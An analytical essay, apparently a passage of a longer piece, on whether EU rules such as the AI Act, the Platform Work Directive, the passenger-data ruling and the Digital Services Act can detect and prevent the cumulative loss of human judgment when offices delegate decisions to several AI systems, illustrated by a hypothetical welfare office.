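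**Article 72** requires the provider to monitor the system after selling it, by collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These include Article 14, so the provider should in principle check whether people can still oversee the system effectively after five years. This is the best basis in the Act for tracking overseers' skills over time.

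The 2026 amendment made Article 72 less demanding in practice. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, a change intended to give providers more flexibility, according to the recitals. The Commission could include override rates or tests with planted errors in the template, but providers would not have to use it.

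| Article of the AI Act | Covers many decisions? | Covers several systems together? | Requires checks on skill over time? | Treats lost judgment as a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management (provider) | Yes, all intended use and foreseeable misuse | No, only the risks of one system | Partly: regular reviews, but only of risks that design or information can reduce | No, only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
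| 14, design for oversight (provider) | Yes, the whole period of use | No, it refers to "the high-risk AI system" | Only by implication, from "effectively" | No, oversight is a means of reducing the same risks |
| 26, staffing and monitoring (deployer) | Yes, the system's operation | No, the duties apply to each system separately | Only by implication, from "necessary competence" | No, the deployer must suspend use only for the same kinds of risk |
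| 27, impact assessment (some deployers) | Yes, how long and how often the deployer will use the system | Partly: the deployer must describe the process, which may involve other systems | Weakly: before first use, with updates if the facts change | Only if it leads to harm to the people affected |
| 72, monitoring after sale (provider) | Yes, performance over the system's lifetime | Partly: interaction with other AI systems "where relevant" | Partly: continued compliance includes Article 14 | No, the test is compliance with the other requirements |

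The first column shows an advantage over individual review, and the last column shows the main weakness. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Union gave examples of the risks that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. The list is not exhaustive, but every example is a fault or vulnerability of the system, and people can lose their judgment even when a system works perfectly.

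Laux and Ruschemeier read the Act more favourably. Since Article 14 warns only against excessive reliance on machines, the legislators may have been willing to tolerate human errors as long as decision-making power did not shift to AI systems. If so, the Act gives some weight to human autonomy for its own sake. However, Article 14(2) defines the aim of oversight as reducing risks, and a provider could rely on that wording.

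### Eight systems in one welfare office

Caseworkers in a hypothetical welfare office make ten judgments about each benefit claim, such as whether the documents are genuine, who lives in the household, what the medical reports show and whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Every year from 2028 to 2035, the office buys an AI system that takes over one more of these judgments. The example is meant to favour the oversight duties, so all eight systems are high-risk, each comes from a different provider and everyone complies with the Act.

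Each provider recognises that caseworkers will get out of practice at the judgment its system takes over. It adds a training module, notes that this judgment is only a tenth of the job, and finds the remaining risk acceptable. The office writes an impact assessment for each system and assigns trained overseers to it. By 2035 the caseworkers make only two of the ten judgments themselves, although every system passed its own assessment.

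The result depends partly on the baseline. Each system removes 10% of the judgments in the caseworkers' original job. As a share of the judgments they were still making when it arrived, the first system removes 10%, the fifth 17% and the eighth 33%. The Act does not specify which baseline to use. An office that measured against the remaining judgments might have hesitated before buying the eighth system, but by then 70% of the original judgments had already gone.

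Overseeing the systems also involves judgment. If caseworkers independently decided 5% of the cases that the systems handle, they would make 24% of their original judgments instead of 20%. They might also become better at the two judgments they have kept, since they have more time for them. But one skill can depend on another, so a caseworker who no longer reads medical reports may find it harder to decide whether an illness excuses a missed appointment.

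Because of this dependence, the provider of one system may notice the effects of the other seven. In 2028, the provider of the document checker tested it with caseworkers who still made the other nine judgments themselves. Those caseworkers caught 16 of 20 planted errors. When the provider repeats the test in 2035, caseworkers catch only nine. The software has not changed, but people can no longer oversee it as effectively, and under Article 72 the provider should investigate.

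The provider could improve its own screen or instructions, but it could not make the office withdraw any of the other seven systems, and it may not know about them. Article 72's reference to interaction with other AI systems most naturally means technical links, such as when one system's output becomes another's input. A court could also apply it to systems that affect each other because the same people oversee them, but the words "where relevant" leave the provider a lot of discretion.

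**The office is the only organisation that necessarily knows about all eight systems.** When it carries out an impact assessment under Article 27, it has to describe the process in which it will use the system. An honest description in 2035 would mention the seven systems already in place. The office would then have the information it needs to see the cumulative loss, but Article 27 would not require it to assess the eight systems together.

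The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, could encourage offices to do so. Under the amended Article 27(5), it must develop a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, to simplify the assessment for deployers. It could add questions about which other AI systems support the same staff and which judgments the staff still make without them. There is a precedent for assessing effects across many decisions, since EU law already requires digital labour platforms to regularly evaluate how their automated systems affect workers.

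Public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database, so the welfare office would appear there eight times. But registration does not lead to a combined assessment, and the 2026 amendment divides supervision. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. National authorities supervise the other systems, as well as the welfare office as a deployer. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through the market surveillance authority. Such a body could compare all eight files if its mandate covers lost judgment.

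### What a provider can know about a deployer's staff

A provider might object that it cannot be responsible for the skills of people it never meets. The Act partly supports this objection, because Article 9 excludes risks that the provider cannot reduce, and monitoring under Article 72 relies partly on data that deployers choose to share.

But the provider does not need to know the staff personally, because its software could record how long overseers spend on each case, how often they reject an output and how many planted errors they catch. The welfare office could send the provider totals for all its caseworkers, which would limit the surveillance of individuals. Laux and Ruschemeier mention that efforts to reduce bias in American courts similarly include keeping a record of past decisions.

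The Act sets no frequency for such tests, and Langer and colleagues leave open whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger one. A fall in the number of planted errors caught, from 16 to nine, would be a sensible trigger, but detecting it requires an earlier baseline measurement.

Bauer suggests using contracts to make the ability visible. In his model, a firm that sells AI-produced expert work promises that its human staff can step in when the AI fails. Customers cannot see whether this is true, so the firm commits to paying them if the staff fail too. Because customers can prove only some failures, the payment has to exceed the loss:

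*payment ≥ loss ÷ probability of proving the failure*

If a failure costs €10,000 and a customer can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise to pay at least €20,000 for each proven failure. If the AI that checks the work runs on the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, both may make the same mistake, and the failure becomes harder to prove. If the customer can prove only 40% of failures, the minimum payment rises to €25,000.

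Courts may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the loss. Since 2015, English courts have been able to enforce such clauses if they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. But Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving professional skill as such an interest. His approach would also do little for a benefit claimant, who has no contract with the firm that supplies the welfare office's software.

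### Whether lost judgment harms a fundamental right

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and no fundamental right guarantees that an institution's employees keep their skills. The best argument that the Act still protects those skills is that some rights depend on them. Recital 48 lists the rights to an effective remedy and to good administration among those that AI systems may affect. Recital 58 mentions the right to an effective remedy in connection with systems that decide on public benefits.

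Good administration includes a duty to examine each case carefully and impartially, to hear the person before taking a measure against them, and to give reasons. Suppose a claimant tells the welfare office that the software misread her medical report. If none of the caseworkers can read such a report without the software, the office can hear her but cannot properly consider what she says, and its reasons will only restate the software's output. An appeal to a court may also help her less if the court receives no independent account of why the office refused the claim.

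On this reading, a decline in judgment is a risk to fundamental rights even before it harms any particular claimant, so the provider would have to consider it under Article 9 and the office under Article 27. The reading is reasonable because both articles concern foreseeable risks as well as actual harm.

It has three limits, however. The Charter's right to good administration applies to EU institutions. The Court of Justice has also treated it as a general principle that binds national authorities, but only when they implement EU law. Many benefit decisions rest on national law alone, and it is disputable whether using a system regulated by the AI Act is enough to bring them within EU law.

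The right also does not bind private banks. An applicant to a private bank can rely on data protection, equality and consumer law, but has no general right to have the bank's officers examine her case carefully.

Even in the welfare office, the right protects claimants, not caseworkers' judgment for its own sake. The office could argue that software gives claimants better administration if it decides more claims correctly than people do. A few capable caseworkers might be enough to handle objections. Under this reading, the minimum level of human judgment that public bodies must keep is therefore well below what they had before they bought the software.

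### What the European Parliament warned about

The European Parliament, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, seems to go further, warning that people may miss opportunities to "gain experience and refine their skills and knowledge of AI systems". Because the final recitals omit this warning, one might infer that the legislators considered lost skills and decided to leave them out.

The passage's origin weakens that inference. It appears in paragraph 57 of the European Parliament's *Relazione AIDA Intelligenza Artificiale* (2022), which its special committee on AI in a digital age wrote on the Parliament's own initiative, not as an amendment to the AI Act. According to the Parliament's official summary, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, it adopted the resulting resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The warning's absence from the recitals therefore does not show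 that anyone deleted it from a draft of the Act. The passage also cannot be the source of Article 14's clause on automation bias, since the Commission had included that clause in its proposal a year earlier.

The context is also narrower than the quotation suggests. The paragraph appears in a chapter on external policy and security, shortly after passages on autonomous weapons, malware and critical infrastructure. Its wording is ambiguous, because "of AI systems" may apply to "skills" as well as "knowledge". The committee may have worried that people would not learn enough about AI, rather than that caseworkers would forget how to judge a claim.

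In paragraph 78 of the same report, on the labour market, the European Parliament expresses concern that AI could lead to "deskilling" and to low-paid work with little autonomy. In paragraph 97, it calls for attention to broader societal harms as well as risks to individuals. Two years before the AI Act became law, the Parliament had thus recognised both the loss of skills and the limits of looking only at individuals.

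This history gives modest support to the argument that Articles 14 and 26 imply a duty to preserve overseers' skills. The remedy proposed in paragraph 57 was safe design and meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training, which closely resembles what those two articles require. But a provider could answer that the legislators knew how to mention deskilling and did not. A court would in any case give more weight to the Act's wording and purpose than to a separate resolution.

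### Systems outside the high-risk list

The welfare office example assumed that all eight systems were high-risk. If three of them only prepared material for the caseworkers and qualified for the exemption in Article 6(3), none of the five articles in the table would apply to those three, even though together they would account for three tenths of the caseworkers' original judgments. The articles also would not cover an ordinary chatbot that drafts letters for an office or suggests how to deal with a difficult colleague.

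The Commission can narrow this gap. It must consider every year whether to amend Annex III, and it can add uses in the listed areas if they pose a comparable risk. The criteria include how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it. However, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk do not include whether its design is particularly likely to cause automation bias. They also do not include the cumulative effect of many minor systems.

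Exempt systems are also harder to count. Their providers must still register them, but the 2026 amendment reduced the information they must supply. Public authorities do not have to register their use. The EU database would therefore contain five entries for the welfare office instead of eight, and nobody could tell from it that the office had delegated four fifths of its judgments.

### The duties for general-purpose models

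Many office tools outside the high-risk list run on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of the most advanced models. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are the only part of the Act that expressly refers to risks to society as a whole.

Under Article 3(65), a **systemic risk** must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it and their customers.

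Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The assessment must include risks from the model's use. A widespread loss of judgment fits much of this description, because if thousands of welfare offices, banks and hospitals delegated decisions to the same few models, the effects could reach across the EU and be difficult to reverse.

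The obstacle is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. People can lose skills to quite simple software, as happened to the accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade with an automated system, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models. The better answer is that weaker software could take over routine calculations, while an advanced model can also take over assessing a medical report or a claimant's excuse. A loss of judgment on that scale may be specific to the most capable models, even if the loss of individual skills is not.

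The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can comply. Developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but according to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition does not cover what happens in the welfare office, where the caseworkers could shut down their model at any time but would then be unable to decide the claims themselves.

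Harmful manipulation does not fit either, because it concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and a caseworker can come to depend on advice that is honest and usually correct. The Code also mentions the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk, but only as a factor that may make other harms more likely. Developers do not have to assess it as a harm in itself.

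Signatories must also identify any risks beyond the four listed that could be systemic, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A developer could include a gradual loss of human judgment among these, and the AI Office could press it to do so. But the Code leaves the initial assessment to the developer, which profits when customers delegate more decisions to its model.

If all eight of the welfare office's systems ran on one model, its developer would be the only company involved in all the lost judgments. It could measure how many organisations used the model for decisions about people, and design the model to ask caseworkers for their own view before answering. But it would still not know what the caseworkers had decided for themselves in 2027, and Article 55 would give it no power over how many judgments the office delegated.

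## EU rules that examine many decisions together

Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act largely separate the human check on an individual decision from the examination of the practice behind it. EU laws on app-based work, air travel and online content combine the two. These laws aim to secure fair working conditions, public security and safer online services, not to preserve human judgment, but a duty to prevent a cumulative loss of judgment could reuse parts of them.

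### Couriers, drivers and the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Algorithms assign their jobs, set their pay and can cut off their access to work. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), regulates how the companies behind these apps use algorithms. According to recital 8, automated systems increasingly take over functions that managers usually perform, such as allocating tasks, setting schedules and evaluating work.

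**The directive covers decisions that automated systems "take or support".** Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a delivery company's software flags couriers for suspected fraud and a manager decides each case. Under Article 22, a courier may first have to show that the manager had no real part in the decision. Under the directive, however much influence the manager had, the courier can demand an explanation and a review, and the company must include the decision in its regular evaluation.

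The directive also covers systems that don't use AI, such as a fixed rule that suspends anyone who rejects five deliveries in a row. A decision must still significantly affect the worker, but the definition expressly lists the pricing of individual assignments, so a company would struggle to exclude its pay algorithm by arguing that each delivery is worth only a few euros.

Article 10 requires the company to involve workers' representatives in evaluating, at least every two years, how these decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. A case from Bologna shows why it helps to examine many decisions together. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court there ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rider learns little from one bad shift, but comparing riders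 who went on strike with riders who did not would reveal the pattern.

The company must also provide enough staff for oversight and evaluation. They need competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, much as under Article 26 of the AI Act. The directive also prohibits the company from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising them for doing this job. A manager who overrides many suspensions therefore has protection that the AI Act does not give a bank's loan officer.

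If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the company must act to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it. Workers' representatives receive information on the evaluation, and workers and authorities can request it. Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern data protection, and the maximum fines are the same as for breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR.

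Under Article 10(5) of the directive, only a human being may suspend or restrict a worker's account, end the contract or take an equally harmful decision. A manager who confirms 200 suspensions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over two minutes for each. The directive sets no minimum time for each decision, so an inspector would have to argue that the company lacked "sufficient human resources".

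### From one complaint to the whole system

Article 11 sets out workers' rights over individual decisions. They can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and discuss it with a competent contact person. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also request a review, and the company must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

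Under Article 11(3), if a decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. In either case, it must also take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future. Article 22 of the GDPR does not link one person's successful review to how everyone else is treated. Under a rule like Article 11(3), the first ruling that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful would have obliged the Australian department to change the method for everyone.

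The deadlines are poorly coordinated, though. The company must reply within two weeks of the worker's request, but it must correct an infringing decision within two weeks of taking it. If a courier requests a review ten days after her suspension, the deadline for correcting the suspension falls ten days before the deadline for replying.

Self-employed workers have weaker rights. Representatives who act only for self-employed workers can see information on the evaluation, but have no right under Article 15 to take part in it. If all of an app's couriers are genuinely self-employed, the company may have no workers' representatives to involve in the evaluation. Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation.

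The evaluation covers effects on couriers and drivers, but not on the managers whose work the software has taken over. A company could find that its couriers are fairly paid and rarely suspended by mistake, yet never check whether any manager could still plan a shift without the software. The directive comes closest to addressing skills in recital 50, which mentions "limited learning at work" and limited influence over tasks, but only as causes of stress and anxiety among platform workers.

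### Four countries on time

EU member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a survey for the news site EUobserver, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). About ten others had completed consultations or published plans, according to a Hungarian summary of the survey, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive.

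Eight countries had not published a draft by the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. One was Germany, where the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, passed a resolution on 25 September asking the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Court of Justice can fine governments that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

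Until their country acts, couriers generally have to rely on existing law, which can still lead to large fines. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But no German or French app has to carry out the two-yearly evaluation yet, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

### Air passengers and false matches

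Airlines send the booking data of passengers on flights into and out of the EU to national passenger information units. Under a 2016 directive, these units automatically compare the data with databases and predetermined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

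The Court relied on error figures from a 2020 Commission working document. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the automated match was wrong for at least five out of every six people identified (paragraph 106). In lending and welfare systems, this would be called an override rate of at least 83%.

EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, considered this ample evidence that the automated analysis was unsuitable. The Court accepted that the errors limited its suitability, but noted that the system had identified passengers who posed a risk. The number alone does not show whether the analysis is suitable, because the people the units are looking for are rare. If one passenger in 10,000 deserved a closer look (an invented figure), a group in which one in six deserved it would be a very useful starting point. But the other five would also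 come under suspicion, and the sixth would not have been proven to be a criminal.

The Court's answer to the errors was human review. It held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the later check by people (paragraph 124). It then set out what this check requires:

- Officers must individually review every match and must not pass it on unless it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion.
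- Member states must give these officers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for judging both the match and whether the automated processing discriminates.
- The units must document the automated processing and the human review.
- When the units revise the criteria that produce matches, they must use their experience to reduce false ones.
- Authorities that act on a match must, where applicable, prefer the result of the human review to the automated result.

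*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, adds that the Court seems to require authorities to notify people after a match, so that they can decide whether to go to court.

The judgment connects human competence to the legality of a whole system more closely than Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 14 of the AI Act does. If officers only confirmed matches, the Court's reason for considering the system suitable would no longer hold. Clear criteria, which the Portuguese authority had found missing in the exam-monitoring case, should help to prevent this. The Court wanted the criteria to guide the analysis, not replace it, but very detailed criteria could reduce an officer to ticking boxes.

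**The error figure depends on the reviewers' decisions.** Suppose the software produces 600 matches and careful officers reject 500 of them, giving a recorded error rate of 83%. A few years later, the officers trust the software more and reject only 300 of 600 similar matches. The recorded error rate falls to 50%, even though the software has not improved. The judgment does not require a separate test, such as planting false matches, that would expose the decline in the officers' reviewing.

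The officers also see only the people the software has flagged, so they get no practice at recognising those it misses.

### Online platforms and published error rates

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, applies to services such as social networks and online marketplaces. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Small firms are mostly exempt.

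Under Article 15, platforms must also report publicly on their moderation at least once a year. The report must state how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and, for automated moderation, indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. The largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year, break down the accuracy indicators by language and state how many people they assign to moderation.

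Complaints alone are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. Suppose software removes a million posts, users complain about 20,000 removals, and staff reverse 8,000, which is 40% of the contested removals but 0.8% of all removals. The true error rate could be higher than 0.8%, because many users never complain, and it is probably lower than 40%, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. The platform could estimate the rate by having moderators judge a random sample of removals without seeing the software's verdict. But Article 15 does not prescribe this method, and it works only if the moderators are still good at judging posts.

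Articles 34 and 35 go furthest beyond individual decisions. The largest services must assess each year the systemic risks from their design, functioning and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. They must consider their moderation systems, among other factors. They must then reduce the risks, for example by changing how they moderate or devoting more resources to it. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine the services up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

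These articles can require a company to examine harm that no single user could prove. But a loss of judgment among moderators would be relevant under them only if it contributed to one of the listed risks, for instance by leading to wrongful removals that restricted freedom of expression.

| | Unit of assessment | Who takes part | What they must measure or examine | What follows from a bad result |
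|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | One decision, and all significant decisions that a company's systems take or support | Workers, their representatives and the company's overseers | Effects on workers, including equal treatment | Correction or compensation, and a change to the system or an end to its use |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | One match, and the criteria and databases behind all matches | Reviewing officers, data protection officers, supervisory authorities and courts | False matches and discrimination | The match goes no further, and the unit revises its criteria |
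| Digital Services Act | One moderation decision, a service's moderation over a year, and the largest services' effects on society | Users, qualified staff and, for the largest services, auditors and the Commission | Reversed decisions, the accuracy of automated moderation, and systemic risks | Reversal, publication and, for the largest services, a duty to reduce the risk |

### What a duty to preserve judgment would need

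None of these rules would show that people in an institution are making fewer decisions themselves and making them less well. To detect this, an assessor would need to count the judgments people still make, test how well they decide without the system, and look across all the systems they use.

**A count of human judgments** already exists in content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users whether they used automated means to moderate content, and submit their reasons for each decision to a public database. Each entry records whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a human. A welfare office could similarly record which of the ten judgments in each benefit claim its caseworkers still make. It would have to compare the result with figures from the year before it bought its first system.

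To measure how much influence people have, which the count would not show, caseworkers could record their own view of some claims before they see the software's answer. Suppose the software disagrees with them in 100 claims and a later check shows that the software was right in 60. Caseworkers who judged every disagreement correctly would change their minds in those 60. If they change their minds in 95, they are probably deferring to the software.

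None of the three sets of rules includes a test of how staff decide without the system, although the passenger-data case shows why such a test matters. The welfare office could fill this gap by testing staff on old claims each year, if it recorded a baseline beforehand and included new staff.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring that an organisation's systems be examined together. Its evaluation covers all the systems a company uses to monitor workers or to take or support significant decisions about them, whereas most of the AI Act's duties apply to each high-risk system separately. A similar evaluation of the welfare office would cover all eight of its AI systems, including any that are exempt from the high-risk rules. It would have to examine both what caseworkers can still do and how claimants fare.

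The directive also offers a model for participation. Companies must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated systems. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice if they need one, and the company must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. In a welfare office, caseworkers' representatives would know which skills caseworkers were losing, and claimants' organisations could report errors that the office no longer noticed.

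Finally, a law could require the office to return some claims to its caseworkers if they performed well below the baseline without the software. Otherwise, the office could publish the decline every two years and do nothing about it.

### Cost, accuracy and surveillance

The first objection is that testing adds work. If ten caseworkers handle 1,000 claims a month, each decides an average of 1,200 a year. Adding twenty test claims a year would take less than 2% of each caseworker's time, but someone would also have to establish the correct answers, which is difficult where good caseworkers disagree. The burden is heavier for small organisations. In the directive's recitals, the European Parliament and Council ask member states not to burden small firms unnecessarily, and the Digital Services Act exempts them from many duties. But an office with two caseworkers can lose half its experience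 when one retires, so exempting small organisations would leave out some of the most fragile ones. Small offices that use the same software could share a test.

**Human decisions may also be less accurate.** Suppose caseworkers decide 90% of claims correctly and the software 95%. If a law reserved a fifth of the office's 12,000 annual claims for people, about 120 more claimants a year would receive a wrong decision, or 1,200 over ten years. These errors might be justified if practised caseworkers would immediately notice a software failure that would otherwise cause 3,000 wrong decisions, but only if such a failure were likely enough. Testing caseworkers on old claims avoids the extra errors, because no claimant receives the test answer, but it gives them less practice than real cases. A reasonable law would therefore start with tests and require more human decisions only where the results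 declined.

Caseworkers may have the strongest objection, because a record of their every judgment, change of mind and test score would let their employer watch them closely. The directive's recitals state that electronic monitoring can be intrusive. Caseworkers who feared for their jobs might also sometimes override the software just to look independent. The law could forbid managers to use the results to discipline or dismiss caseworkers, much as the directive protects overseers.

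It could also keep individual scores from managers altogether without losing much useful information, because the test is meant to assess the office as a whole, and the office's total is more reliable than one caseworker's score. A caseworker who answers 18 of 20 test claims correctly one year and 16 the next may have had harder claims the second year. But if all ten caseworkers together fall from 180 correct answers out of 200 to 160, on claims of similar difficulty, chance is an unlikely explanation.
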